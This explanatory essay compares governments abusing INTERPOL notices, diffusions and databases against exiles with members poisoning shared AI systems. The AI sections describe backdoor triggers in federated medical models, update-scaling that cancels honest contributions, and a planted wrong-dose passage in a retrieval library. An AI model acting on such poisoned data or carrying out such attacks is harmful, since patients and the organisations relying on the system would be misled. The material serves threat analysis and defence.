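# Trusted participants corrupting shared systems: INTERPOL notice abuse and poisoning in AI

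## Shared systems and the members who write to them

A shared system is a database or model that several parties may write to and all of them rely on. Examples include INTERPOL's police databases and an AI model that several hospitals train together. Governments have repeatedly used their national police bureaus to enter dissidents living abroad into INTERPOL's files as fugitives wanted for crimes such as fraud, and border officers in other countries have detained people because of those entries. In a hypothetical AI case, one hospital sends a corrupted contribution to a joint diagnostic model, which then misses tumours at all the other hospitals.

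The bureau and the hospital are both trusted participants, meaning members, employees or suppliers with authority to contribute, so neither had to break in. Much of ordinary computer security offers little protection against trusted participants. Passwords establish who sent an entry, and encryption keeps others from altering it on the way, but neither prevents a genuine police bureau from submitting a false accusation.

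### INTERPOL and its national bureaus

INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, lists 196 members in its *Member countries*. It carries information between national police, who make all arrests under their own law. Each member country hosts a National Central Bureau (NCB), a police office that links the country's forces to the network. The General Secretariat, headquartered in Lyon and staffed by police officers and civilians, coordinates daily work and houses the databases. The members meet each year in a General Assembly to decide policy and adopt rules.

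Two articles of INTERPOL's Constitution limit what may pass through the network. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, Article 2(1) requires the organisation to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Article 3 strictly forbids it any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. Article 3 is easy to apply to a request that names an openly political offence, but much harder to apply to one that alleges embezzlement, because the paperwork can look the same whether the charge is genuine or invented.

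INTERPOL works on the assumption that its members act in good faith, and its *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2024) give that assumption legal form. Under Article 128, data count as accurate and relevant "a priori" once a bureau has entered them into a police database. The bureau is fully responsible for what it enters, and the receiving country is fully responsible for any action it takes as a result. If a doubt arises, the General Secretariat must consult the bureau concerned, so the party under suspicion is also a main source of clarification.

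Officials in Lyon cannot reinvestigate a fraud in another country, and requiring full proof of every entry would probably make the network too slow to catch anyone at a border. But because the network doesn't require that proof, a bureau's false entry starts out with the same standing as a true one.

### Notices, diffusions, messages and databases

A notice is a request or alert that the General Secretariat publishes to all members, usually because a bureau has asked for it. Its colour marks its purpose. INTERPOL's *About Notices* lists yellow for missing persons, blue for information about someone's identity, location or activities, and green for a warning about the criminal activities of someone considered a possible threat to public safety. A Red Notice is a request for police to locate a wanted person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition, but it is not an arrest warrant.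 *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Charlie Magri and Ted Bromund, puts the 2025 total at 27,525 notices of all colours. Bromund's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects* puts the number of Red Notices among them at 19,568, about 26 per cent more than the year before.

A bureau sends a diffusion directly to the members it chooses, and a copy goes into an INTERPOL database. Bureaus sent 30,015 diffusions in 2025. They can use a diffusion to request an arrest, as they can with a Red Notice. Recipients get it by email before the General Secretariat has finished its legal review, with a warning that the review is incomplete. Under INTERPOL's rules, a bureau should choose a diffusion when it wants a smaller audience or when its request "does not justify or does not qualify for" a notice.

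Direct messages are the least formal channel. IELR's *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (2026) likens the system to secure email between member states. A bureau can write to one or more counterparts about any operational matter, and can ask them to find or arrest a named person. INTERPOL keeps a copy in its police databases only if the sender agrees or also sends the message to the General Secretariat. Under a 2024 amendment, the General Secretariat may read messages it did not receive only with permission or when it becomes aware of a possible breach of the rules. Magri and Bromund point out in EJIL: Talk! that a government whose Red Notice INTERPOL has refused as political can write to its counterparts the next day and ask for the same arrest on the same facts.

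INTERPOL members send far more messages than anything else, but published figures for the volume conflict. INTERPOL's *NEXUS*, which describes a new messaging platform, gives more than 28 million a year, a figure that already appeared in INTERPOL (2021). Cyril Gout, a senior official, told an INTERPOL interviewer in 2026 that members exchange up to 20 million a day, which would come to billions a year and is inconsistent with the older figure. The cautious estimate is tens of millions a year. Even at 28 million, members exchange nearly 500 messages for every notice or diffusion. Most are presumably routine, but the totals do not show how many ask for an arrest.

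Bureaus also write to standing databases. INTERPOL's *Our databases* lists collections of fingerprints, DNA profiles, stolen vehicles and works of art, among others. According to INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)*, the database of stolen and lost travel documents holds around 138 million records, and officials searched it 3.6 billion times in 2023, with 232,423 matches. Only the country that issued a document can add it, so a bureau cannot invalidate a foreigner's passport. But a bureau can still report its own country's passports as stolen, and dissidents abroad often travel on passports issued by the state pursuing them.

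### A model that several organisations train

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A diagnostic model might take in the pixels of a scan and return the probability of a tumour. Engineers train it on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. The software runs a scan through the model and uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the answer was. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, the model usually does well on scans that were not used in training, provided the examples were sound. Nobody writes the diagnostic rules by hand, and they are difficult to work out from the finished parameters, so the effect of bad examples can stay hidden.

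A single hospital may have too few scans of a rare disease to train a model, and privacy law may stop several hospitals from pooling theirs. Federated learning lets members train a model jointly while keeping their data and sharing only changes to the model. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for one round of training.

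1. A central server sends the current joint model to the hospitals taking part.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans.
3. Each hospital subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, and it sends the server this update and no scans.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates, adds it to the joint model and sends out the result for the next round.

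The last step, federated averaging, is a single line of arithmetic. Write Gₜ for the joint model after round t, Δᵢ for the update from hospital i, nᵢ for the number of scans that hospital used, and k for the number of hospitals in the round. Then

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ, where wᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

A hospital with twice as many scans has twice the weight. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen federated-learning platforms from companies and universities, and all fourteen offered this weighting rule.

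A member's weight fixes its share of the average but does not limit the number it sends. For example, if four hospitals hold 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 scans, their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the three largest each want to raise a certain parameter by 0.02, together they contribute 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The smallest hospital can cancel this by sending −0.18, since 0.1 × −0.18 = −0.018. If it sends a larger negative number, the parameter falls. Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit how far a dishonest minority can move the result. The server must also trust each hospital's count of the scans it used, since the scans never leave the building.

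The number of participants also affects how often an attacker can take part. Chen and colleagues focus on networks of phones and similar devices, where the server picks a random sample of participants each round, so a given attacker may seldom be chosen. In a consortium of four hospitals, every member may well take part in every round.

### A knowledge base that a model consults

Several parties can also write to an AI system without training it. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text from parameters that normally stay fixed after training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements those parameters with documents that the system looks up when it receives a question.

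*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. It begins with the source documents. Software then cuts them into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a user asks a question, the system finds and ranks the passages that best fit it. The system adds the best ones to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes an answer from this text, and the system delivers it to the user.

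A dozen clinics and several drug suppliers might share a library of treatment guidelines to which any of them can post. One supplier could add a passage that gives a wrong dose, worded much like the question a doctor would ask. When a doctor asks that question, the system retrieves the passage, and the model may repeat the dose. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the attacker does not need to alter the model or the user's question. The passage also stays in the library, where the system can retrieve it again when another doctor asks something similar.

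### Poisoning, backdoors and Byzantine participants

Poisoning means corrupting an AI system through the data or model changes that participants contribute to it. The wrong dose in the guideline library is one example. In federated learning, a hospital can falsify its own records, say by labelling tumours as healthy tissue, and then train on them as usual, or it can directly alter the update it sends to the server, which is a list of numbers in either case.

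Some poisoning simply makes the model worse, and the other members have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so it is harder to notice. The dishonest hospital might add a small grey square to the corner of some cancer scans and label those scans healthy. The joint model can learn that the square means "healthy" while remaining accurate on scans without it, so a test on ordinary scans would not reveal the backdoor. A false fugitive entry is somewhat similar, since the police database still works for everyone except the person named in the entry.

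Engineers planning for the worst kind of member call it a Byzantine participant. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some of them are traitors. A traitor may send any message, including "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another.

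With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent the loyal ones from reliably agreeing on a plan. If the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat, then either the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because a general can then show the others what the commander sent.

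The Byzantine assumption is deliberately pessimistic. It covers malice, incompetence and broken equipment, so a defence that works under it does not depend on guessing anyone's motives. Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine" only for attacks that degrade a model generally and treat backdoors separately, but the 1982 definition covers both.

In the federated procedure above, each member reports to one server and has little opportunity to send different members different information. A police bureau has plenty of opportunity, because it can send a carefully worded notice request to the General Secretariat and a blunter message to a few chosen countries. The General Secretariat will not ordinarily see the second message.

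### Three questions to ask of a shared system

Anyone protecting a shared system, whether it holds police records or model parameters, needs to know who may write to it, what happens before an entry takes effect, and who can undo that entry.

A shared system often has more writers than members. INTERPOL's rules let each bureau authorise other public bodies in its country to enter data directly, and the bureau is responsible for them. A hospital's update likewise depends on the staff who label its scans and the companies that supply its software.

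An entry may face a review, a delay or neither before it takes effect. A Red Notice needs the General Secretariat's approval first, but a direct message does not. Under plain federated averaging, an update changes the joint model in the same round it arrives. A new passage in a knowledge base can shape answers as soon as the software has indexed it.

The General Secretariat can delete a notice, but national police may already have copied it into their own systems, and each country has to correct its own copy. The keeper of a knowledge base can delete a passage but cannot undo what users have already done based on the answers it produced. A poisoned update is harder to remove. The server has added it to the parameters and later training rounds have built on the result, so subtracting the update would not restore the model that honest training would have produced. If the server kept only the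 sum of the updates, it does not have the individual update to subtract.

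## How governments have used INTERPOL's channels against dissidents

Governments were using the police network against political exiles before INTERPOL had its present constitution. In 1950 its predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, published a Red Notice for Czechoslovak dissidents who had hijacked several planes to West Germany. Hijacking is a crime whatever the hijackers' politics, but J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, believed the network should not pursue refugees from the Eastern Bloc and ordered the United States to withdraw. *Why Interpol's Member Nations Should Reject Its New Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund and Grossman, 2026) traces the 1956 constitution and its ban on political activity to the US withdrawal.

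Governments continued to use INTERPOL against dissidents despite the ban. In 2006 Syria acted on a Red Notice and deported a man named Mazrae to Iran, although the United Nations had recognised him as a refugee. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Interpol's red notices used by some to pursue political dissenters, opponents*, Iran jailed him for two years and sentenced him to death, and his family told a UN rapporteur that torture had left him paralysed. Human rights observers then lost track of him.

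Much of the detail about recent years comes from a whistleblower who gave thousands of internal INTERPOL documents to the BBC World Service and the French investigative outlet Disclose. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026), a series that began on 26 January, draws on confidential reports, tables of the notices in circulation and correspondence between national bureaus. The correspondence is most useful for understanding the less formal channels, which outsiders rarely see.

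### Red Notices

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from Xinjiang in western China, moved to Turkey in 2012. When police in Istanbul began to question him, he left for Amsterdam to seek asylum. He was changing planes in Casablanca, Morocco, in July 2021 when officers detained him on a Red Notice that China had requested. INTERPOL withdrew the notice in August, apparently after receiving new information, but Hasan spent 43 months in a Moroccan jail. Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, interviewed him after his release. He now lives in Canada and is angry that INTERPOL did not check who he was before circulating the request.

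INTERPOL withdrew the notice a few weeks into that imprisonment. This cancelled its request but could not force Morocco to release the prisoner. In *The Red Notice Trap*, the lawyers Keith and Davies (2026) conclude that China has abused Red Notices and that Hong Kong is now part of the same pattern. They want national law to require a domestic legal basis for any detention prompted by INTERPOL data.

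Democracies also misuse the system, though rarely, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes*. Japan began proceedings against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson in 2012 and obtained a Red Notice. Watson spent five months in prison in Greenland in 2024 and narrowly avoided extradition. In June 2025 INTERPOL acknowledged "the political elements" in the case. Watson had waited 13 years for the notice to be removed, and had missed his brother's funeral in Canada because he did not dare travel home.

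Transnational repression usually means that a state tries to silence its own nationals abroad. Watson was not a Japanese exile, so his case falls outside that definition, but it still counts as abuse of INTERPOL. Bromund (2025) explains in *How the Abuse of Interpol Contributes to Transnational Repression* that INTERPOL treats a request as political if political influence lies behind it, even when the target is not a politician or party activist.

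Terrorism charges are common in the Turkish cases. The journalist Akin Olgun, a refugee who had become a British citizen, posted in March 2021 about President Erdoğan's son-in-law moving to an expensive London suburb. In October 2022 Greek police arrested him at Rhodes airport as a suspected terrorist, and he spent more than a month in prison. Olgun told Turkish media that the accusations dated from 1995. Disclose's article on Turkey, *Interpol*, reports that he got the notice removed only in 2024. Yaser Ornek, whom Turkey accused of links to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, had held refugee status for two years when German police stopped him on a Bavarian road in July 2022. He spent twelve days in prison on a notice from 2019, and INTERPOL removed it two months later.

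Shabnam Khudoydodova belonged to Group 24, an opposition movement that Tajikistan has banned. When she tried to cross from Belarus into Poland in June 2015, border officers told her that Tajikistan had accused her of terrorism. Belarus jailed her for eight months, and she says she was tortured. INTERPOL took nearly a year to remove the notice against her. She says officers at European airports still detained her three more times between 2018 and 2023, and let her go because she was a refugee.

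Part of the explanation, according to Disclose's *Interpol turning blind eye to persecution by Tajik dictatorship*, is that Poland, which had taken Khudoydodova in, had added her name to a separate INTERPOL counter-terrorism file. Her name stayed there from August 2019 to November 2022, and she didn't know about this second entry until the journalists told her.

The Tajik bureau also obtained Red Notices against a father, a mother and their children as alleged Islamic State fighters. The father supported a banned opposition party. A European country jailed one son for forty days based solely on INTERPOL's information. In October 2023 the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), which decides complaints, found that Tajikistan had supplied no "precise information" about his involvement with Islamic State.

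### Diffusions

Russia sent a diffusion for Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian opera and theatre director who had run a theatre in Moscow until 2014. Italian police detained him on 17 December 2021 as he was about to fly home from visiting his sister in Naples. Russia accused him of committing fraud at the theatre. He says the fraud never happened and that Russia made the request because he had publicly criticised Vladimir Putin.

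Lavrenchuk spent 35 days in jail and another two months under house arrest. INTERPOL eventually judged the case political and removed his name, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a magnesium plant that the Russian authorities wanted to nationalise. In June 2022 they accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and he fled to France and applied for asylum. Russia then circulated a diffusion against him through INTERPOL. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reports that he could not rent an apartment and that his bank accounts were frozen. He also could not travel outside France for nearly two years.

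Pestrikov complained to the CCF, which told him seven months later, in April 2024, that the entry had been removed. In its conclusions, the CCF called the Russian information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. Russia had made the request after March 2022, when, following the invasion of Ukraine, INTERPOL began requiring its headquarters in Lyon to approve every Russian notice and diffusion, so officials there had apparently approved this one.

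### Direct messages

A bureau that only wants to locate someone can ask other bureaus directly. Armen Aramyan, who founded the Russian student outlet Doxa, covered the 2021 protests in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A Russian court sentenced him to two years of community service for involving minors in dangerous activities, and he left the country before serving it. On 17 February 2023, the Moscow bureau asked its counterparts in Armenia and Germany to check their population, immigration and criminal registers and pass on anything useful. The message did not mention that Aramyan was a journalist in exile.

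Germany's federal police, citing data protection, would not tell Disclose whether they had replied. Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026), a summary of the BBC's findings, reports that the available documents do not show whether they did, but that the journalists' source believes Russia got an answer. Aramyan doubted that Russia expected Germany to hand over his address, but he thought even small pieces of information would be useful to the Russian authorities.

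Two other requests succeeded. The Moscow bureau asked the Turkish bureau about Lyubov Sobol, an anti-corruption activist close to Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service, and received detailed information about both. Free Russia Forum says INTERPOL itself disclosed the information, but Disclose describes an exchange between the two national bureaus in which INTERPOL supplied only the channel.

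The exchange about Karakulov took place while Russia was under INTERPOL's corrective measures, which, according to Disclose, already covered the Russian officers' emails. Sobol and Karakulov had no notice to contest. As Magri and Bromund observe in EJIL: Talk!, a person targeted by such a message ordinarily never learns that it exists.

### Stolen cars and cancelled passports

On 29 August 2024, police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a human rights activist and opponent of the Belarusian president Alexander Lukashenko, and seized her car because it was listed in INTERPOL's database of stolen vehicles. Nearly two months after the deceptive listing came to light, INTERPOL removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database. Disclose does not report how many of them belonged to exiles.

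An entry about a car contains only a registration and a report of theft, with no accusation against the driver. A reviewer in Lyon looking for political charges would have to know who owned the car to suspect anything.

Turkey used the database of stolen and lost travel documents on a much larger scale. After the attempted coup of July 2016, the government blamed the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen and cancelled hundreds of thousands of passports on political grounds. It entered some of them in the INTERPOL database, where a match can stop a traveller at any border. According to an internal document that Disclose obtained, INTERPOL deleted close to 74,000 Turkish passports and other travel documents between 2016 and 2021. Disclose also reports that INTERPOL barred Turkey from the database, but that Turkish officials still managed to enter another 560 documents in 2023, all of which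 INTERPOL considered problematic.

The best-known target is the basketball player Enes Kanter Freedom, then in the NBA, whose passport Turkey cancelled in May 2017 while he was in transit through Romania. Bromund emphasises that INTERPOL can do little in such a case, because it can delete the false report of a lost passport but cannot make Turkey issue a valid one. The traveller may be stuck in an airport without papers, in a country that has no dispute with him.

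### Ordinary charges and changes of channel

INTERPOL does refuse requests that are openly political. In 2022 it turned down Russian requests against the journalist Alexander Nevzorov, the blogger Veronika Belotserkovskaya and others. Russia had charged all of them with spreading "fakes" about its army, according to Meduza's *Interpol declines to extradite Alexander Nevzorov and several other writers and journalists* (2022). But Russia's diffusions against Lavrenchuk and Pestrikov, who faced financial allegations, reached police abroad.

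Some officials choose charges that hide a case's political motive. Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) describes leaked recordings from 2021 in which senior Belarusian police, including staff of the country's INTERPOL bureau, discussed how to present political cases as ordinary crimes. They favour charges such as tax evasion and fraud. Serbia detained the Belarusian filmmaker Andrei Hnyot, who had taken part in the 2020 protests, on a Red Notice alleging tax evasion. He spent a year in detention before his release in late 2024.

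In a Turkish memo from June 2025, the deputy director of the Ankara bureau recommended the same method to police and judicial authorities. The memo concerned Levent Kenez, a journalist in Sweden whom Turkey accuses of belonging to the Gülen movement. To get INTERPOL's help against him, the deputy director advised replacing that accusation with a more credible one, such as illegally collecting or disclosing personal data. The attempt has not worked so far. Kenez himself published the memo in the outlet Nordic Monitor, so it comes from the person it targets, but the plan fits what Belarusian officials discussed on tape.

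However, the charge does not have to be innocuous. The Tajik and Turkish cases got through with accusations of terrorism, perhaps because border police and reviewers are reluctant to clear a possible terrorist. INTERPOL also published a Red Notice for Yasir Arman, a well-known Sudanese opposition leader, at the Sudanese regime's request. Bromund can find no credible reason for that notice and attributes it to a mistake.

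Governments also appear to change channels when INTERPOL starts checking one of them. The clearest evidence comes from the INTERPOL department that oversees corrective measures. In January 2025 it listed "flagrant violations" by Russia, including messages about notices and diffusions that INTERPOL had already declared non-compliant. This means Russian officers were still writing to foreign colleagues about people whom INTERPOL had refused to list.

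Just Security cites documents leaked from Turkey's intelligence service as evidence that Turkey was using the passport database to get around the 2018 restrictions on its Red Notices. Nordic Monitor's parent network published the documents in 2019. INTERPOL refused 773 Turkish requests over five years, all against alleged Gülen supporters. A senior Turkish official gave lawmakers the same figure, according to Turkish Minute.

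Turkey cancelled Freedom's passport in 2017, and INTERPOL's deletions go back to 2016, so Turkish officials were already using both channels before the 2018 restrictions, though the restrictions probably made the passport database more attractive. There is even less evidence that tighter controls pushed Belarus towards another database. Its bureau was under closer supervision when Tsepkalo's car appeared in the stolen-vehicle file, and Disclose infers that officials had looked for a database with fewer checks.

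The newest channel is the Silver Notice, which helps police trace criminal assets. Some countries were already testing it when INTERPOL's General Assembly voted unanimously in Hong Kong to adopt it formally and open it to worldwide use (INTERPOL, 2026). Ben Keith, a defence lawyer, considers the notice a real help in tracing stolen money. But he told Newsweek that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice and predicted that a person could go bankrupt before getting one removed. Pestrikov's frozen accounts suggest how a government could harm an exile's finances even without a notice designed to trace assets.

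### What the leaked figures can and cannot show

About 86,000 Red Notices are in circulation, and fewer than one in ten is public. That total came from INTERPOL's press office. The ranking by country came from the leak, and INTERPOL has never published one. In September 2024 the countries with the most valid Red Notices were:

| Country | Red Notices in circulation |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,817 |
| Peru | 4,457 |
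| Tajikistan | 3,493 |

Of the 30 countries with the most INTERPOL notices, 21 were not democracies by the Economist's Democracy Index. China ranked seventh for notices and Turkey ninth. Russia also had 5,240 diffusions in circulation.

A high total does not prove abuse, because a country may have many real fugitives or police who are diligent about listing them. Peru is second in the table, and Disclose's main article makes no accusation against it. Tajikistan's total is harder to explain. The country has about 10 million people, with roughly one Red Notice for every 2,900 of them, and far more notices in all than China. Its bureau cites young Tajiks who joined Islamic State's Central Asian wing. Some certainly did, but Disclose also identified at least fourteen opponents and Muslims without links to armed groups whom Tajikistan had pursued through INTERPOL.

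Complaints come closer to measuring abuse, because the CCF has examined each case. Over the past decade, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the CCF, and at least 400 of them got a Red Notice or diffusion cancelled, according to Free Russia Forum's summary of the BBC report. Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026) notes that Russia drew more complaints, and lost more cases, than any other country. Across all countries, at least 322 people had their files removed in 2024.

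Disclose describes the same figure in two ways. According to its main article, the CCF reviewed 194 Russian files in 2024, and close to half broke INTERPOL's rules. According to its article on Moscow, 194 people lodged complaints that year. If 194 is the number of files reviewed, Russia lost about half the cases decided. If it is the number of new complaints, about half had already succeeded, and the share among decided cases was probably higher, because complaints can take many months and some of those lodged in 2024 would still have been open at the end of the year. Nothing published so far shows which description is right.

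Even exact complaint figures would miss many cases. Someone who doesn't know about an entry cannot contest it, and many people find out only when an officer stops them. Belarus's bureau has made this worse by restricting access to its data, so the CCF may not tell a person whether INTERPOL holds a file on them. If the bureau gives vague reasons for the restrictions, the CCF cannot compel it to disclose more. Russian exiles may also complain more often than Tajik ones because they have more money and better lawyers, which would push Russia up the ranking for reasons unrelated to how its police behave.

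A cancelled notice was not necessarily abusive, either. Disclose also reports that a corruption network centred on the INTERPOL bureau in Moldova and a former CCF chairperson got Red Notices against at least 28 alleged criminals removed. Those removals would presumably look much like successful complaints in a table of totals.

No one can calculate what share of all requests is abusive. Bromund tries to do so with figures for 2021, when INTERPOL rejected or cancelled 1,319 requests and members circulated 23,716 Red Notices and diffusions. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give the share, because some of the 1,319 were cancellations of alerts from earlier years and the number of requests members made is unknown. Bromund believes abuse is either constant or growing, but concedes that deletions may be rising partly because more lawyers now look for bad entries.

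### INTERPOL's reply

INTERPOL told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on factual errors or misunderstandings of how its systems and the CCF work. JURIST's account does not specify the errors. INTERPOL gave Disclose the figure of 86,000 but did not answer its questions about Russia. A spokesperson told Newsweek that INTERPOL carefully reviews every Red Notice request and re-examines a case when new information arrives. It did so within weeks in Hasan's case.

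INTERPOL also points to the criminals it helps to catch, and its critics do not dispute this. Disclose, one of those critics, credits it with helping to make possible the arrests of Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, later convicted over the genocide at Srebrenica, and of the Calabrian mafia leader Rocco Morabito. INTERPOL (2026) reports that a recent search for high-priority fugitives, with investigators from 57 countries, led to 21 arrests. Governments cannot deal with false entries by ignoring every Red Notice, because their police would miss people like these.

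Charlie Magri, a defence lawyer who used to work at INTERPOL, wants it to publish Red Notice statistics for each country. INTERPOL refuses. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that its data rules forbid releasing figures for individual countries, and that naming countries under corrective measures could harm police cooperation against organised crime. The second argument has some merit, since INTERPOL also needs the Russian bureau's help with real murderers. It is less clear how publishing a yearly total of notices per country would endanger an investigation. Without those totals, outsiders still depend on a leaked table from September 2024.

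## Checking a request before it circulates

Until 2014, police in other countries could see a bureau's accusation before anyone at INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon had examined it. *Strengthening respect for human rights strengthening INTERPOL*, a report by Fair Trials, a charity that campaigns for fair criminal justice, describes the procedure as it stood in 2013. Bureaus uploaded their requests through i-link, an online system connected to INTERPOL's databases. Each upload created a temporary record marked "request being processed", which the General Secretariat reviewed within 24 hours. Diffusions went straight to other bureaus, as they still do.

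Within a day, a border force can copy a name into its own system, and INTERPOL's later refusal of the request would not erase it there.

INTERPOL changed the procedure in stages. In a statement quoted by Little Atoms, it said it had since September 2014 applied stricter checks before any Red Notice became visible to members. Wahl (2019), in *EP Study*, dates the new rules for vetting requests and a new policy on refugees to 2015. According to Fair Trials' summary of that policy, refugees should not be the subject of Red Notices or of diffusions requesting their arrest and extradition. In 2016 INTERPOL set up the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists that reviews requests.

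Jürgen Stock, then INTERPOL's Secretary General, said in Euronews (2023) that he had introduced the 2016 reforms to protect the integrity of Red Notices. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, treats the reforms as a response to outside criticism. Critics had said, among other things, that the CCF could not cope with the growing number of complaints. Stopping more bad requests before they circulate would mean fewer people need to complain.

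### One request's path through the Task Force

Suppose a bureau requests a Red Notice for a former deputy mayor who now lives abroad and is accused by prosecutors of embezzling public money. The case is invented, but the review steps come from INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* page and INTERPOL's interview with Carla Delle Donne, a senior lawyer on the Task Force.

The bureau does the first compliance check on its own request. An honest bureau may find a missing document this way, but one whose government wants to punish the deputy mayor has little reason to stop the request.

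In Lyon, the Task Force checks that the request contains the identity details, court information and purpose that the data rules require. Software flags possible compliance risks, though INTERPOL doesn't explain on its page what the software looks for. Staff also search INTERPOL's other databases, where they might find that the same bureau made a request about the deputy mayor two years ago and INTERPOL refused it.

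Reviewers work in regional groups and follow their region's politics daily, especially elections and unrest. Together they speak around forty languages. If the deputy mayor's party lost power in a coup last spring, a reviewer should know. INTERPOL gives a recent change of power and a dispute between two member countries as examples of reasons for caution.

The reviewers also check whether the deputy mayor has diplomatic immunity or refugee status. Refugee status should normally rule out the notice, but the Task Force has to know about it, and asylum authorities usually keep their decisions confidential. A person may also gain refugee status after the notice is issued, as did Yaser Ornek, whom German police stopped on a Turkish notice.

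The Task Force asks for more information only if the initial screening raises a doubt. It can then ask the requesting bureau for more court documents, or ask another country's bureau what happened to an earlier extradition request. If a judge there refused to extradite the deputy mayor because the case looked political, that ruling may be the best independent evidence available. But the screening may not raise a doubt about a request that names a little-known person, cites an ordinary charge, and comes from a country that is not in the news.

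The Task Force then authorises or refuses the request. When it refuses, it tells the bureau why, which helps an honest bureau correct a mistake but could also help a dishonest one learn which charges to avoid next time. A refusal under Article 2(1) or Article 3 bars further cooperation on the case through INTERPOL, although a bureau can evade the ban by sending direct messages. The domestic prosecution can continue, and the government can still approach other countries without going through INTERPOL.

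Delle Donne says the checks are usually quick. They have to be, given the number of staff. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*, which discusses a report by the democracy organisation Freedom House, puts the Task Force at 45 people for an average of more than 10,000 Red Notices a year. INTERPOL published nearly twice that many Red Notices in 2025. Notices of every colour and diffusions totalled 57,540 that year, or about 1,280 for each of 45 people, which is roughly six per working day. Many need little research, but the total leaves out requests the Task Force refused. The same team also re-examines old notices, including those from before 2016, and trains police in member countries.

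### Who sees a request before the review ends

According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, it reviews only Red Notices before members receive them. However, INTERPOL introduces the Delle Donne interview by saying that members receive notices and diffusions "only after a robust review".

| Type of request | What other countries can see before the Task Force decides |
|---|---|
| Red Notice | Nothing |
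| Wanted-person diffusion (asks for an arrest or a restriction on movement) | The chosen recipients have it by email, with a warning, but it does not appear in database searches |
| Other notices and diffusions | Members can find the entry in INTERPOL's databases, with a warning that the review is incomplete |

An officer who checks a passport against INTERPOL's databases should therefore not get a match from an unreviewed diffusion. But the receiving bureau already has the email and can put the name into its national system. Red Notice Monitor, a blog edited by the defence lawyers Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, says the warning is there to prevent premature action. The warning works only if the police who read it decide to wait. A government that knows an exile will land in a particular country that afternoon may gain more from sending that country a diffusion than from requesting a Red Notice.

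There is good reason to show some requests immediately. Police looking for a missing child need the yellow notice at once, and a mistaken one will probably do less harm than a mistaken request for an arrest. Showing blue notices immediately is harder to justify, because a government can use one to find out where a dissident lives. The Task Force can hide a doubtful entry while it investigates, but other countries may have read it by then.

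Some blue requests turn out to be political. INTERPOL refused or cancelled 246 blue notices and diffusions in 2024, 15 of them under Article 3, according to NGM, an Australian law firm that analysed the published figures.

### What the refusal figures measure

INTERPOL refused or cancelled 1,598 Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions in 2023 and 2,462 in 2024, an increase of 54 per cent. NGM gives the reasons for the 2024 decisions:

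| Reason | Refusals and cancellations in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 (human rights) | 111 | 4.5% |
| Article 3 (political, military, religious or racial character) | 194 | 7.9% |
| Other reasons | 2,157 | 87.6% |

The "other reasons" include missing information and a requesting country's failure to cooperate. Red Notice Monitor suspects that some political cases fall into this category. For example, if the deputy mayor's government never answers the Task Force's questions, the Task Force can refuse the request for lack of cooperation without deciding whether the case is political. So the 194 is best read as a minimum. Many of the other 2,157 requests probably just had bad paperwork, but INTERPOL has not published a finer breakdown.

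It is also unclear why the total rose. Members may have sent more requests or worse ones, reviewers may have become stricter, or the Task Force may have cancelled more old notices. Figures for refusals and cancellations in 2025 might help settle this, but INTERPOL does not appear to have published them. It has published that year's totals for notices and diffusions in circulation.

Dividing the 2,462 by the 15,548 Red Notices that INTERPOL published in 2024 does not give a refusal rate, because the 2,462 includes diffusions and cancellations of notices from earlier years. The 15,548 also leaves out diffusions and every request that INTERPOL refused.

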